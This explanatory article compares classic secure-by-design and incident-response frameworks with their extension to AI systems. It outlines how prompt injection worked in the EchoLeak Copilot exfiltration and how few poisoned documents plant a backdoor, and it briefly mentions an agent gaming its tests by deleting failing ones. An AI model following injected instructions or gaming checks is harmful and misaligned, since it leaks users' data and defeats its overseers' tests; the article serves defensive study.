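# Secure by design and incident response for AI systems, compared with earlier cybersecurity frameworks

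## What do secure by design and incident response mean in ordinary cybersecurity?

Secure by design means that a technology's maker treats security as a goal from the first design decision and takes responsibility for it instead of leaving it to the customer. Incident response is the organised work of preparing for security incidents, detecting, analysing and containing them, recovering, and learning from what happened. Organisations need both because careful design reduces the number of break-ins but does not eliminate them. Computer scientists, software companies and governments developed both over about fifty years for ordinary software and networks, and since 2023 security agencies have also applied them to artificial intelligence (AI).

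Two US agencies wrote much of the guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, publishes security standards and guidelines for federal agencies, and companies often use them voluntarily. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend government networks and critical infrastructure, and advises software makers and their customers.

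### The basic vocabulary

Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read information. Integrity means that nobody can change it without permission, and availability means that permitted users can get at it when they need it. The computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder used the same three-part division in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which sorted security violations into unauthorised release, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. They added that in all three cases the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system.

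A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone cause one of these harms, and a patch is an update that removes the flaw. A control is a technical or organisational safeguard, such as a second login factor, a locked server room or a rule that staff keep logs for a year. Least privilege means giving each user and program only the access needed for its job. Defence in depth means layering controls so that the failure of one does not expose the whole system. CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023) gives the example of a stolen account, which lets the thief reach little if the organisation kept the account's privileges narrow.

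### Secure by design, from 1975 to 2023

Saltzer and Schroeder started from penetration exercises on a large number of general-purpose systems. In every exercise, users wrote programs that got at information they had no right to. Even systems whose designers had cared about security had flaws, and nobody had a method for building a large system without them. Success is hard even to define, because proving a system secure means showing that its designers anticipated every possible threat.

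What they could offer was experience, in the form of eight design principles. Saltzer had listed five the year before, drawn from work on an early multi-user system named Multics, according to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* (2012). The eight are:

- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple. Ordinary use seldom exercises the improper paths into a system, so people have to find them by line-by-line inspection, which only works on something small.
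- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless a rule grants it. A mistake then locks out a legitimate user, who notices quickly. A mistake in a list of exclusions lets someone in, and perhaps nobody notices.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance.
- Open design: rely on secret keys or passwords, never on attackers' ignorance of how the mechanism works.
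- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys, which different people or programs can hold, as for a bank's safe-deposit box.
- Least privilege: besides limiting the damage from an accident, this shortens the list of programs to audit after a misuse.
- Least common mechanism: share as little machinery between users as possible, because anything shared is a path along which information can leak.
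- Psychological acceptability: make protection easy enough that people apply it correctly out of habit.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Breaking one is a reason to review the design again, though the design may be fine.

They also discussed compromise recording, an idea from physical security in which a system that cannot prevent a theft at least keeps a reliable record of it. For example, an army that knows the enemy has its battle plan can draw up another. They objected that a clever attacker can undo both the damage and the record. Incident responders now depend heavily on logs, and the objection still applies to any log an intruder can edit.

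Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Commercial pressure probably explains some of this, because features help sell software but each one makes it more complex.

Microsoft turned such principles into a production process. In December 2001 Michael Howard, a security specialist at the company, spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Bill Gates and left him a copy of the book *Writing Secure Code*, as Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022). In January 2002 Gates sent a memo making "trustworthy computing" the company's highest priority. According to Microsoft's *Trustworthy Computing at 10*, the most visible result was the Security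 Development Lifecycle (SDL), which the company made mandatory for its own developers and later published for developers elsewhere. Microsoft says the SDL became part of its development process in 2004.

Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe how it works. The SDL leaves the ordinary phases of a software project in place and adds security work to each:

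- Requirements. The product team gets an adviser from a central security team, who stays with the project until release.
- Design. The team writes down the attack surface, meaning every point at which an outsider can interact with the software. It then builds a threat model: for each component, which assets the component handles, through which interfaces someone could reach them, what could go wrong, how likely that is, and which countermeasure answers it.
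- Implementation. Programmers follow coding standards, review code, run tools that scan it for known kinds of flaw, and feed the program deliberately malformed input ("fuzzing").
- Verification. The team holds a "security push", a concentrated round of review and testing that takes in old code as well as new.
- Release. Two to six months before the software is complete, security staff independent of the developers carry out a Final Security Review. Its purpose is to give management a picture of how well the product will stand up to attack, since finding every remaining flaw is infeasible.

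After release, the developers continue to receive vulnerability reports and issue patches. Lipner and Howard report that outsiders discovered vulnerabilities at a significantly lower rate in software developed under the SDL than in earlier software. This is Microsoft's account of its own products, though the company had just reorganised its engineering around the process and had reasons to want to know whether it worked.

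The phrases "secure by design" and "secure by default" already appear in the 2005 paper, with meanings close to today's. Secure by design meant building software to protect itself and its information and to resist attack. Secure by default meant assuming that flaws would remain, and so shipping the product with little-used features turned off and with the least privilege it could run on. Both definitions cover the software itself but not who bears the losses when it fails.

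That question is the centre of the guidance that CISA and nine other agencies, from seven countries in all, published in April 2023. Their complaint was that manufacturers had long relied on fixing vulnerabilities after customers had installed the product, and had left customers to apply the patches at their own expense. The agencies wanted most of that burden to move to the manufacturer. CISA and its partners set out three principles, which they reworded slightly in October 2023, when eighteen organisations signed:

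1. Take ownership of customer security outcomes. A manufacturer should judge itself by how secure its customers turn out to be in practice, and should not stop at counting its own effort and spending.
2. Embrace radical transparency and accountability. This includes publishing complete and accurate records of vulnerabilities. The agencies warn against treating a high count of published vulnerabilities as a bad mark, because it can also be a sign that people are looking.
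3. Build the organisational structure and leadership to achieve these goals. Engineers can recommend security work, but senior executives decide whether it happens.

The October text is more concrete about what ownership involves. Many manufacturers ship a product with risky settings and a "hardening guide", instructions for making it safe that the customer must find, understand and carry out. CISA and its partners want manufacturers to ship products with safe settings, include security features at no extra charge (which they compare to seat belts in cars), abolish default passwords, and build in repeated warnings for administrators who turn protections off. They also want manufacturers to remove whole classes of flaw. If a company fixes one place where its program trusts unchecked input, attackers will look for the next, so it is better to change the code base so that the mistake is impossible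 everywhere.

The agencies admit that this may raise development costs, that small manufacturers may struggle with it, and that secure-by-design products will still have vulnerabilities. The guidance is voluntary. The agencies "urge" and "encourage" manufacturers, and suggest that customers press them with hard questions before buying. According to the October text, the three principles apply to all AI systems, although some practices may need modification.

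### Frameworks, catalogues and certificates

Such principles are too general to run a security department on, so organisations use longer documents. Four come up very often, and each has a different purpose.

NIST Special Publication (SP) 800-218, the Secure Software Development Framework, is for people who make software. It collects high-level practices that fit into any stage of a software project, such as reviewing code, choosing well-secured components, keeping a list of the components in a product, and giving outside researchers a way to report flaws. These practices are meant to help developers release fewer vulnerabilities, limit the harm from those that remain, and fix root causes so that the same flaws do not recur.

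SP 800-53 is a catalogue of controls for organisations that run information systems. It sorts them into twenty families, such as access control, audit and incident response. US federal agencies must choose controls from it based on how much harm a failure of each system would do. Other organisations can use it as a reference.

The Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), which NIST published in 2014, lists the results a security programme should achieve but does not prescribe how to achieve them. It originally had five functions: Identify (understanding current risks), Protect (using safeguards), Detect (finding possible attacks), Respond (acting on them) and Recover (restoring what they damaged). Version 2.0 added a sixth function, Govern, in 2024 (ExecutiveGov, 2026). Govern covers strategy and policy. NIST has been restructuring other guidance to match, including its security handbook for executives,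 in a draft from October 2026.

ISO/IEC 27001, published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets requirements for an information security management system. This is the routine an organisation uses to assess its risks, choose controls, assign responsibility, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor can check the organisation against the requirements and issue a certificate, which covers the management system within a stated scope. Buyers easily miss that it does not certify the security of any particular product.

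A framework describes outcomes, a control catalogue describes safeguards, and a certifiable standard sets requirements that an auditor can test. For example, CSF 2.0 includes the outcome that an organisation makes, protects, maintains and tests backups of its data, but does not specify how. SP 800-53 has a system backup control in which the organisation fills in how often it will make backups, with optional additions such as keeping copies at a separate site. An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor would check whether the organisation assessed the risk of losing data, chose backups to address it or recorded a reason for leaving them out, and does what it decided. Many organisations use several of these documents at once. NIST maintains an online tool that links CSF outcomes to SP 800-53 controls, and *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi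 and colleagues, 2025) directs readers to it.

### How incident response came to follow the CSF

That publication is the third revision of SP 800-61, NIST's guide to incidents. Nelson and colleagues take their definition of an incident from a 2014 US statute, and it has two parts. The first covers anything done without lawful authority that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or is about to. The second covers actual and threatened breaches of the law or of security policy. They distinguish an incident from an event, which is anything observable, such as a login attempt. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, and establishing whether it is an incident often takes further analysis.

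NIST first published guidance on incident response in 1991, as SP 800-3. SP 800-61 followed in 2004. According to *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), it was meant to help organisations build an incident response function they did not yet have. The second revision, in 2012, set out a four-phase cycle that many responders still know by heart: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity.

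Suppose ransomware, malicious software that locks files so that the attacker can demand payment, gets into a hospital's network. Staff have already prepared by writing a plan, making backups and deciding who has the authority to shut down a server. They detect the attack when a monitoring tool flags thousands of files changing at once, then analyze it to find out which machines and accounts the attacker controls. To contain the attack, they disconnect those machines from the network and disable the accounts, possibly before anyone knows how the attacker got in. Eradication means removing the malicious software and closing the way in. The hospital then restores its data and checks that it can trust the result. Afterwards, it reviews what went wrong and uses the lessons in its next plan.

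Nelson and colleagues think this picture suited its time. In 2012 incidents were relatively rare and narrow, and response and recovery usually took a day or two, so a separate team could handle each incident and review it at the end. Incidents now happen often, and recovery can take weeks or months. If a team waits until the end of a three-month recovery to share a lesson, it is too late to be of much use. Nelson and colleagues completed the third revision in April 2025. It therefore replaces the closed cycle with incident response spread across all six CSF functions. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself, while Govern, Identify and Protect support it. Teams can add lessons at any time to a part of Identify called Improvement.

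| Phase in the 2012 revision | CSF 2.0 functions in the 2025 revision |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Detect, Identify (Improvement) |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover, Identify (Improvement) |
| Post-incident activity | Identify (Improvement) |

A drawback of the change is that the new document mostly leaves out how to handle incidents, which was the purpose of the 2012 guide. Nelson and colleagues argue that the details now change too often, and vary too much between technologies, for any single static publication to cover them. Instead, they provide a long table of CSF outcomes, rating each as a high, medium or low priority for incident response and adding recommendations for some. For step-by-step instructions, they refer readers to online resources and to playbooks, which are written procedures for particular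 scenarios. They also tell organisations to use whichever life-cycle model suits them best, so a team that likes the four phases can keep them.

The 2025 revision also broadens who takes part in incident response. Incident handlers used to do nearly all the work themselves, but Nelson and colleagues add executives, lawyers, press officers, the owners of the affected systems, and outside firms such as cloud providers. A provider may spot an attack before its customers do, because it can compare what is happening to all of them. It also often has privileged access to their systems, which makes the provider itself a risk. The contract should therefore specify what the provider may do in an emergency, including whether it can switch off a service without asking.

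Planners set two targets for recovery. The recovery time objective is the longest an organisation is prepared to go without a system. The recovery point objective is the most data it is prepared to lose, measured as time back from the failure. If the hospital makes a backup every midnight and the ransomware strikes at three in the afternoon, fifteen hours of records are lost. That loss is within a recovery point objective of 24 hours but not one of four hours, which would require a backup at least every four hours. To meet a recovery time objective of eight hours, the hospital would need the system running again by eleven that night. To meet either target, staff must be able to tell which backup is clean, and an attacker who spent weeks in the network before striking may have compromised several.

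### The words for AI

US law defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people have set. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their non-statutory documents. The text of the order, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, keeps the existing legal definition for now and does not require agencies to change older documents. "SI" in a new federal guideline therefore covers the same systems as "AI" in an old one. It does not mean superintelligence in the usual sense of an intellect beyond any human's. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that officials were mostly complying in early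 December, though both terms appeared on departments' websites. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep "AI".

Either name usually refers to something built on a model, which is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers it learned from examples, rather than from rules a programmer wrote, as in a conventional program. These numbers are called the model's weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. The examples are called its training data. An agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps by using tools, accounts and other software, so it needs its own logins and permissions.

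## Why do AI systems not fit the assumptions of earlier security frameworks?

NIST wrote the CSF and SP 800-53 mainly with conventional software in mind. People who secure such software can usually assume that instructions are separate from data, that a flaw has a specific location and a patch removes it, that the same input produces the same behaviour, that the assets to protect can be listed, and that each account belongs to a person or program with a fixed role. None of these assumptions was ever entirely true, but all five hold less well for AI systems, for different technical reasons.

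### Keeping instructions apart from data

Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website builds each query by pasting the visitor's search text into a line of SQL. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a product name can make the database run it, and perhaps hand over every customer's record. Attackers have used this technique, called SQL injection, for nearly thirty years. Programmers can prevent it with a parameterised query, in which they send the database a command with a blank in it and send the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

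Prompt injection looks like the same mistake. Someone places text in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows it as an instruction. For example, a recruiter's tool might use a large language model (LLM), a model that produces text, to check whether a CV meets a job's requirements. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve it, and the model does.

The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. David C, a technical director there, argues that the resemblance between the two attacks misleads even experienced security staff. An LLM repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from all the text so far. The recruiter's question and the candidate's CV both arrive as tokens in that text. The model has no separate channel for the CV, so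 developers cannot build the equivalent of a parameterised query.

Developers can make prompt injection less likely to work by training a model to give priority to their own instructions, or by marking which parts of the text came from outside. Blocking known phrases helps less, because an attacker can reword the same request endlessly. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and suggests thinking of an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. A programmer can correct this confusion in conventional software, but David C advises designers to expect it in an LLM and limit what a confused model can do, or to leave the LLM out if the remaining risk is too high. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues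 (2025) likewise found that no current defence fully protects against prompt injection.

The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. Researchers at the company Aim Security found it in January 2025 and told Microsoft privately. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct how it worked. An outsider sends an employee an email that reads like ordinary business. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves that email along with internal material. It follows instructions hidden in the email and puts confidential information into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the information to the attacker without anyone having to click on anything.

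Microsoft had three defences in place. A classifier trained to spot injected instructions failed to flag the email because of its ordinary wording. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it did not cover every way of writing a link. Images could load only from a list of approved sites, but the attack went through a Microsoft service on that list.

Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It announced the flaw on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and knew of no attack on a customer. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The Spanish cybersecurity institute's copy of the record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711*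 (2025), lists the flaw under "command injection", an existing category for conventional software. This classification is close to the comparison David C warns against.

Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from an AI product in commercial use. That description is generous, because EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration and had a predecessor. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which researchers reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. In that attack too, an email made Copilot collect sensitive messages and put them in a link, but the employee had to click on it. Blocking one way to extract data does not stop the model from following instructions in other untrusted messages, and about six months after the fix, Aim Security had EchoLeak, a version that needed no click.

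### Finding a flaw and patching it

Programmers usually fix a vulnerability in a conventional program by finding the faulty lines, rewriting them and releasing a patch that others can inspect. A model has billions of weights acting together instead of lines of code, and nobody can yet reliably identify a particular weakness by examining them. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may not be able to check a model's weights for planted weaknesses as they often can with open-source software.

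This makes it hard to undo data poisoning, which is tampering with the data a model learns from or looks things up in to change its behaviour. Poisoning can leave a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. The model behaves normally in any test without the trigger.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Large models learn from so much text that poisoning even a small share would be impractical, so larger models seemed safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

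The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They used about twenty tokens of text per weight, so the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

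At every model size, the attack worked with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016 per cent. For the smallest model, trained on its usual amount of text, the share was 0.0035 per cent, more than twenty times as high, yet the attack worked about equally well. Its success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, so an attacker does not need more of them for a bigger model.

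Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. In one experiment, the trigger made an existing model switch from English to German. In another, they poisoned fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into a helpful assistant, so that the trigger made the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They also tried the closest equivalent to a patch by continuing to train the language-switching model on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, at speeds that varied with how they had mixed in the poison, and they could not say what caused the differences.

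The study has limits. It tested an attack that makes models produce gibberish, which is easy to measure but does little harm, and its largest model had 13 billion weights, much smaller than the leading models. The researchers also placed the poisoned documents in the training data themselves, while an actual attacker would have to get them past any selection and cleaning the developer does. Still, one person could write 250 web pages.

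More training may not completely remove an unwanted behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of behaving in some way, there are prompts that will produce that behaviour. Providers therefore often repair the software around the model. After EchoLeak, for example, Microsoft's changes included removing some kinds of link and image from outside content before Copilot reads it, according to Reddy and Gujral.

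### Getting the same behaviour from the same input

An LLM calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one partly at random. The same request can therefore get a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. An agent's behavior can also vary because the web pages and messages it reads may have changed since its last run. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 said this variation makes incidents difficult to reproduce.

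An attack on an LLM may succeed on some attempts and fail on others, so one failed attempt does not show that the system is safe. Suppose a malicious email tricks an assistant once in every hundred attempts on average, and each attempt is independent. A tester who tries it 100 times has a 37 per cent chance (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times) of never seeing it work. An attacker who sends it 500 times has a better than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Testers of conventional software can often rely on a passed test until somebody changes the code, but testers of an LLM have to estimate how often an attack succeeds. Vassilev and colleagues add that this estimate may be too low for an attacker with more time, resources or luck. The estimate can also go out of date when the provider updates the model.

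Conventional software also has flaws that appear only some of the time, such as faults that occur only when two operations happen in a particular order. Developers can also turn off random sampling in an LLM, which makes its answers much more repeatable. This helps investigators more than testers, because an attacker can still reword a request the model refused, and the model may comply with the new version.

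### Knowing what there is to protect

The CSF's Identify function includes making an inventory of hardware, software, data and suppliers. For AI, the inventory also needs to include the model weights, the training data, the standing instructions a company gives its model, the documents the model retrieves information from and the tools it can use. Assets that no longer match their inventory entries are harder to deal with than a longer list, which is a nuisance but not a new kind of problem.

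A company may restrict its customer database to six employees and then train a model on it. The model can memorise parts of the data and repeat them to anyone who can use it, even though the restrictions on the database still work. Vassilev and colleagues report that some models revealed information such as email addresses at rates above 8 per cent. Researchers have also recovered fragments of newspaper articles by giving a model one sentence and letting it continue. Some methods try to make a model "unlearn" something, but attackers have recovered the supposedly deleted material.

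Training data raises the opposite difficulty, since the developer never controlled much of it. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a large dataset is often a list of links to files on other people's servers. A developer can record the dataset as an asset without controlling who edits those files.

Even an inventory entry that names the model may be too vague. Engineers often quantise a model, storing its weights as less precise numbers, so that it can run on cheaper hardware. Researchers have shown that someone can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision but harmfully once quantised. An organisation that tested only the original could miss the harmful behaviour in the version it deployed. Participants in NIST's workshop wanted detailed records of deployed models, data sources, agents, identities and outside suppliers. This is probably the easiest of the five assumptions to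 repair, because much of the work is better record-keeping.

### Giving each account a fixed purpose

To apply least privilege, an administrator has to know beforehand what an account is for. A payroll program only needs to read employees' hours and make payments, so the administrator can deny it all other access. An agent arranging a team's trip to a conference may need calendars, emails, a payment card and several websites, and it may not be clear which ones until it has started the task. The easy solution is to give the agent broad access, often through the login of the employee it works for.

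When an AI agent uses an employee's login, the logs show the employee's name whether the employee or the agent acted. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains that shared or borrowed logins make it impossible to tell what acted, for whom and with what authority. In October 2026, NIST staff and a co-author from the research organisation MITRE published ten principles for managing agents' identities. The principles call for giving every agent its own identity and temporary, minimal access, and for keeping what it is allowed to do separate from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully support all ten.

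An AI agent can misuse legitimate access even when nobody intends it to. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that an intruder may be a legitimate user, but they had in mind a person who means to break the rules. CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards, lists the risk that an agent may harm security without any hostile input, for instance through specification gaming, where the agent meets a goal as stated but in a way its author did not want. An agent told to make a program pass all its tests might delete the tests that fail, and access controls would not stop it if it had permission to edit those files.

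### NIST's catalogue of attacks

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* gives security teams common names for attacks on AI. The 2025 edition separates predictive AI, which classifies things, such as road signs, or makes forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the kind of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, abilities and knowledge. They also number each type of attack so that organisations can check they mean the same one.

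| Attacker's goal | Example in predictive AI | Example in generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Break availability | Poisoned data makes a classifier useless | Injected text sets the model a long, pointless task |
| Break integrity | An altered stop sign reads as a speed limit sign | Injected text makes the model summarise a document falsely |
| Compromise privacy | An outsider works out whether a person's record was in the training data | An email assistant leaks messages it can read |
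| Misuse | NIST lists none | A user gets round the provider's restrictions on harmful answers |

Supply chain attacks, in which poisoned data or a tampered model arrives from a supplier, have their own heading. Most of the goals in the table are closely related to the traditional ones of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Misuse is the exception, because an authorized customer may get a chatbot to explain something dangerous without anyone stealing or altering data or interrupting the service.

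The catalogue has changed quickly. According to SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, the March 2025 edition renamed the "abuse" category "misuse" and added the numbered index and a section on agents. That section is about half a page long and describes research on agents' security as still at an early stage. NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102, on 9 November 2026. The draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and ways to reduce them, and adds a separate index for those attacks. NIST is taking comments until 18 December, so the details may still change.

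Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that many of the defences they list are supported by experiments but not by proof, and that new defences often look strong until someone tries an attack their inventors had not considered. They also write that securing AI will require ordinary secure software practice as well as these specialised defences.

### Does AI need its own security frameworks?

Some people in security would put ordinary security practice first. As CISA puts it, "Like any software system, AI must be Secure by Design." An AI product runs on servers, has login pages and depends on other people's code. An attacker who finds its administrator's password in a public file doesn't need prompt injection or poisoned data. On this view, most breaches involving AI come from familiar faults, and a new framework could distract organisations from fixing them.

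EchoLeak partly supports this. Of the three defences that failed, only the classifier addressed a problem specific to AI. The other two failures, an incomplete link filter and an approved service that fetches any address it receives, are ordinary web security faults. Reddy and Gujral matched every step of the attack to controls already in SP 800-53.

In 2026, Anthropic's agents reached outside systems during testing. The co-founder of a security company writes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures and the software around its models. The models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test machines connected to the live internet.

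CISA's alert of 30 November 2026 is weaker evidence because it concerns attackers' use of AI. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA found attackers using AI agents target the same vulnerabilities with the same techniques, only faster and on a larger scale.

These individual cases do not show that ordinary faults cause most breaches. Showing that would require a count of breaches by cause, which could easily be skewed. Participants in NIST's workshop said that conventional monitoring may miss prompt injection and changes in a model's behaviour. If so, investigators will find more exposed passwords than injected prompts partly because they know how to look for passwords.

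The SP 800-53 controls that match EchoLeak set the right goals but don't give engineers a method for reaching them. One is input validation, which means checking that incoming information has an acceptable form. That works for a date or a postcode, but nobody knows how to do it reliably for an email in plain English. Another is least privilege, which means giving a system only the access it needs. Copilot could already read only what the employee could read, and it needed much of that to be useful.

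NIST both questions earlier frameworks and builds on them. Its report on the workshop warned that incident response life cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Yet NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a draft guide to managing AI's cybersecurity risks, is organized around the outcomes of CSF 2.0. NIST's request for advice on securing agents, published in the Federal Register (2026), mentioned established measures, such as least privilege, and new ones, such as training models to rank instructions by who gave them. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) counted more than 80 substantive replies to the request.

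*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which covers agents in training and testing, draws on the CSF and SP 800-61. It treats incidents with agents as evidence for traditional security principles, but also as a source of new problems, mainly because agents act on their own and the most advanced ones are skilled at hacking.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about priorities. A company with exposed passwords should fix those before it worries about poisoned training data, and David C would be unlikely to object. Both sides also rely on ordinary controls to limit the damage when a model goes wrong, and the five weakened assumptions don't require anyone to discard the CSF.

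As part of secure by design, CISA and its partners asked manufacturers in 2023 to remove whole classes of flaw from their products. Parameterised queries make this possible for SQL injection, but if David C is right, a manufacturer cannot do the same for prompt injection in a product whose LLM reads strangers' emails. It can restrict what the model is able to do after reading them, or sell a product that does not read them.

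## How are secure-by-design principles applied when an AI system is built and deployed?

Government agencies have mostly applied secure by design to AI by keeping the stages of ordinary secure software development and adding work to each. Much of the later guidance builds on *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK National Cyber Security Centre published in November 2023 with CISA and other agencies, from eighteen countries in all. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the contributors, so some of the companies the agencies wanted to influence helped develop the text.

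The agencies adopted CISA's principle that makers should take responsibility for their customers' security, but it is often unclear who the maker of an AI product is. A company may rent a model from one provider, connect it to a search tool from another and sell the result as its own. The agencies want the provider of each component to take responsibility for the security of everyone who builds on or uses it, because they seldom have the access or expertise to evaluate it. A provider that cannot remove a risk should tell its customers about the risk and how to use the component safely.

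### The 2023 guidelines, stage by stage

At the design stage, a team first makes sure AI is the right way to do the task. It then builds a threat model, as developers do under Microsoft's SDL, but includes attacks such as data poisoning and considers what would happen if the model behaved unexpectedly. The agencies also want developers to treat a model from outside as untrusted code. Some file formats for weights can carry a program that runs when someone loads the file, so developers should scan it first and open it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with nothing valuable in reach. If the AI can change files or send output to other systems, the team limits the actions it can take. The choice of model also affects security, because a simple model is easier to interpret and audit than a large one.

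Developers of conventional software already vet suppliers and keep a list of assets. For the development stage, the agencies extend that list to models, prompts, user feedback and test results, which could show an attacker where a model is weak. Developers should document where the training data came from, what the model is for and how it is likely to fail. They should also publish a cryptographic hash of the model, a short fingerprint computed from the model file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a customer can detect that someone has swapped or altered the model since its release. The hash would not reveal poisoning that happened during training, because the developer would have computed it from the poisoned model.

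Once an AI system is deployed, an attacker who only sends it queries may collect enough answers to imitate the model or recover some of its training data, a threat that owners of conventional software rarely face. The UK National Cyber Security Centre and its partners therefore want providers to protect the query interface as well as the model's files. Before release, providers should red-team the system, with testers acting as attackers. They should also prepare incident plans that cover AI, train responders to use them, and give customers good audit logs at no extra charge. Where possible, providers should offer only the most secure setting.

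Once the system is in operation, the provider monitors its inputs and outputs for both gradual and sudden changes in behaviour. Updates are harder to handle than in conventional software. The agencies recommend automatic updates by default, which is standard advice, but they warn that changing a model, its data or its prompts can change how the whole system behaves. An update that fixes one weakness may therefore invalidate tests a customer has already run. The agencies recommend that providers treat a major update as a new version, offer a preview, and keep versions separate so that customers can test the new one before switching.

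The guidelines describe goals more often than methods. For instance, the agencies say developers should apply "appropriate checks and sanitisation" to inputs, but do not explain how to do that for an email. Most of the text would suit any software project. The additions for AI are there mainly because training data shapes a model's behaviour and a model can leak information through its answers.

### What later documents added

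NIST worked out the development stage in more detail. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, adapted the Secure Software Development Framework to AI models. Their document, SP 800-218A, leaves most of the original tasks in place and attaches recommendations to them. It also has a few new tasks, and these show where NIST thought the original fell short:

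- Before training, developers check the data for poisoning and tampering. They track where each part came from and record which parts have no known origin.
- Developers protect training data and model weights from unauthorised access and changes, and store the two separately.
- They monitor the environments in which they build and train models, so that they notice suspicious activity before release.
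- They include hostile examples in training and testing.

Several of the smaller recommendations address problems particular to AI. Booth and colleagues recommend that a company that trained a model on medical records consider restricting the model to people who may already see those records. This would protect memorised data more dependably than trying to remove the data from the model. They also recommend that developers decide in advance when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version, because rebuilding a model can take a lot of time and money.

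Other recommendations in SP 800-218A ask for more than current tools can do. It rates scanning every model for backdoors as a high priority, but a scan can miss a backdoor that activates only when the input contains its trigger. It is more candid about record-keeping, acknowledging that developers cannot fully trace how training produced a set of weights and asking them to document the gaps. It also leaves out deployment and operation, the stages when an assistant first receives hostile emails.

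The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers the whole life cycle in thirteen principles. It is voluntary, but it separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"), which makes it easier to check whether an organisation complies. It assigns duties to developers, "system operators" who deploy the AI, and "data custodians" who control the data. It also adds a fifth stage, end of life, in which organisations securely delete a model and its data when they retire it, because a discarded copy may still hold confidential material from the model's training.

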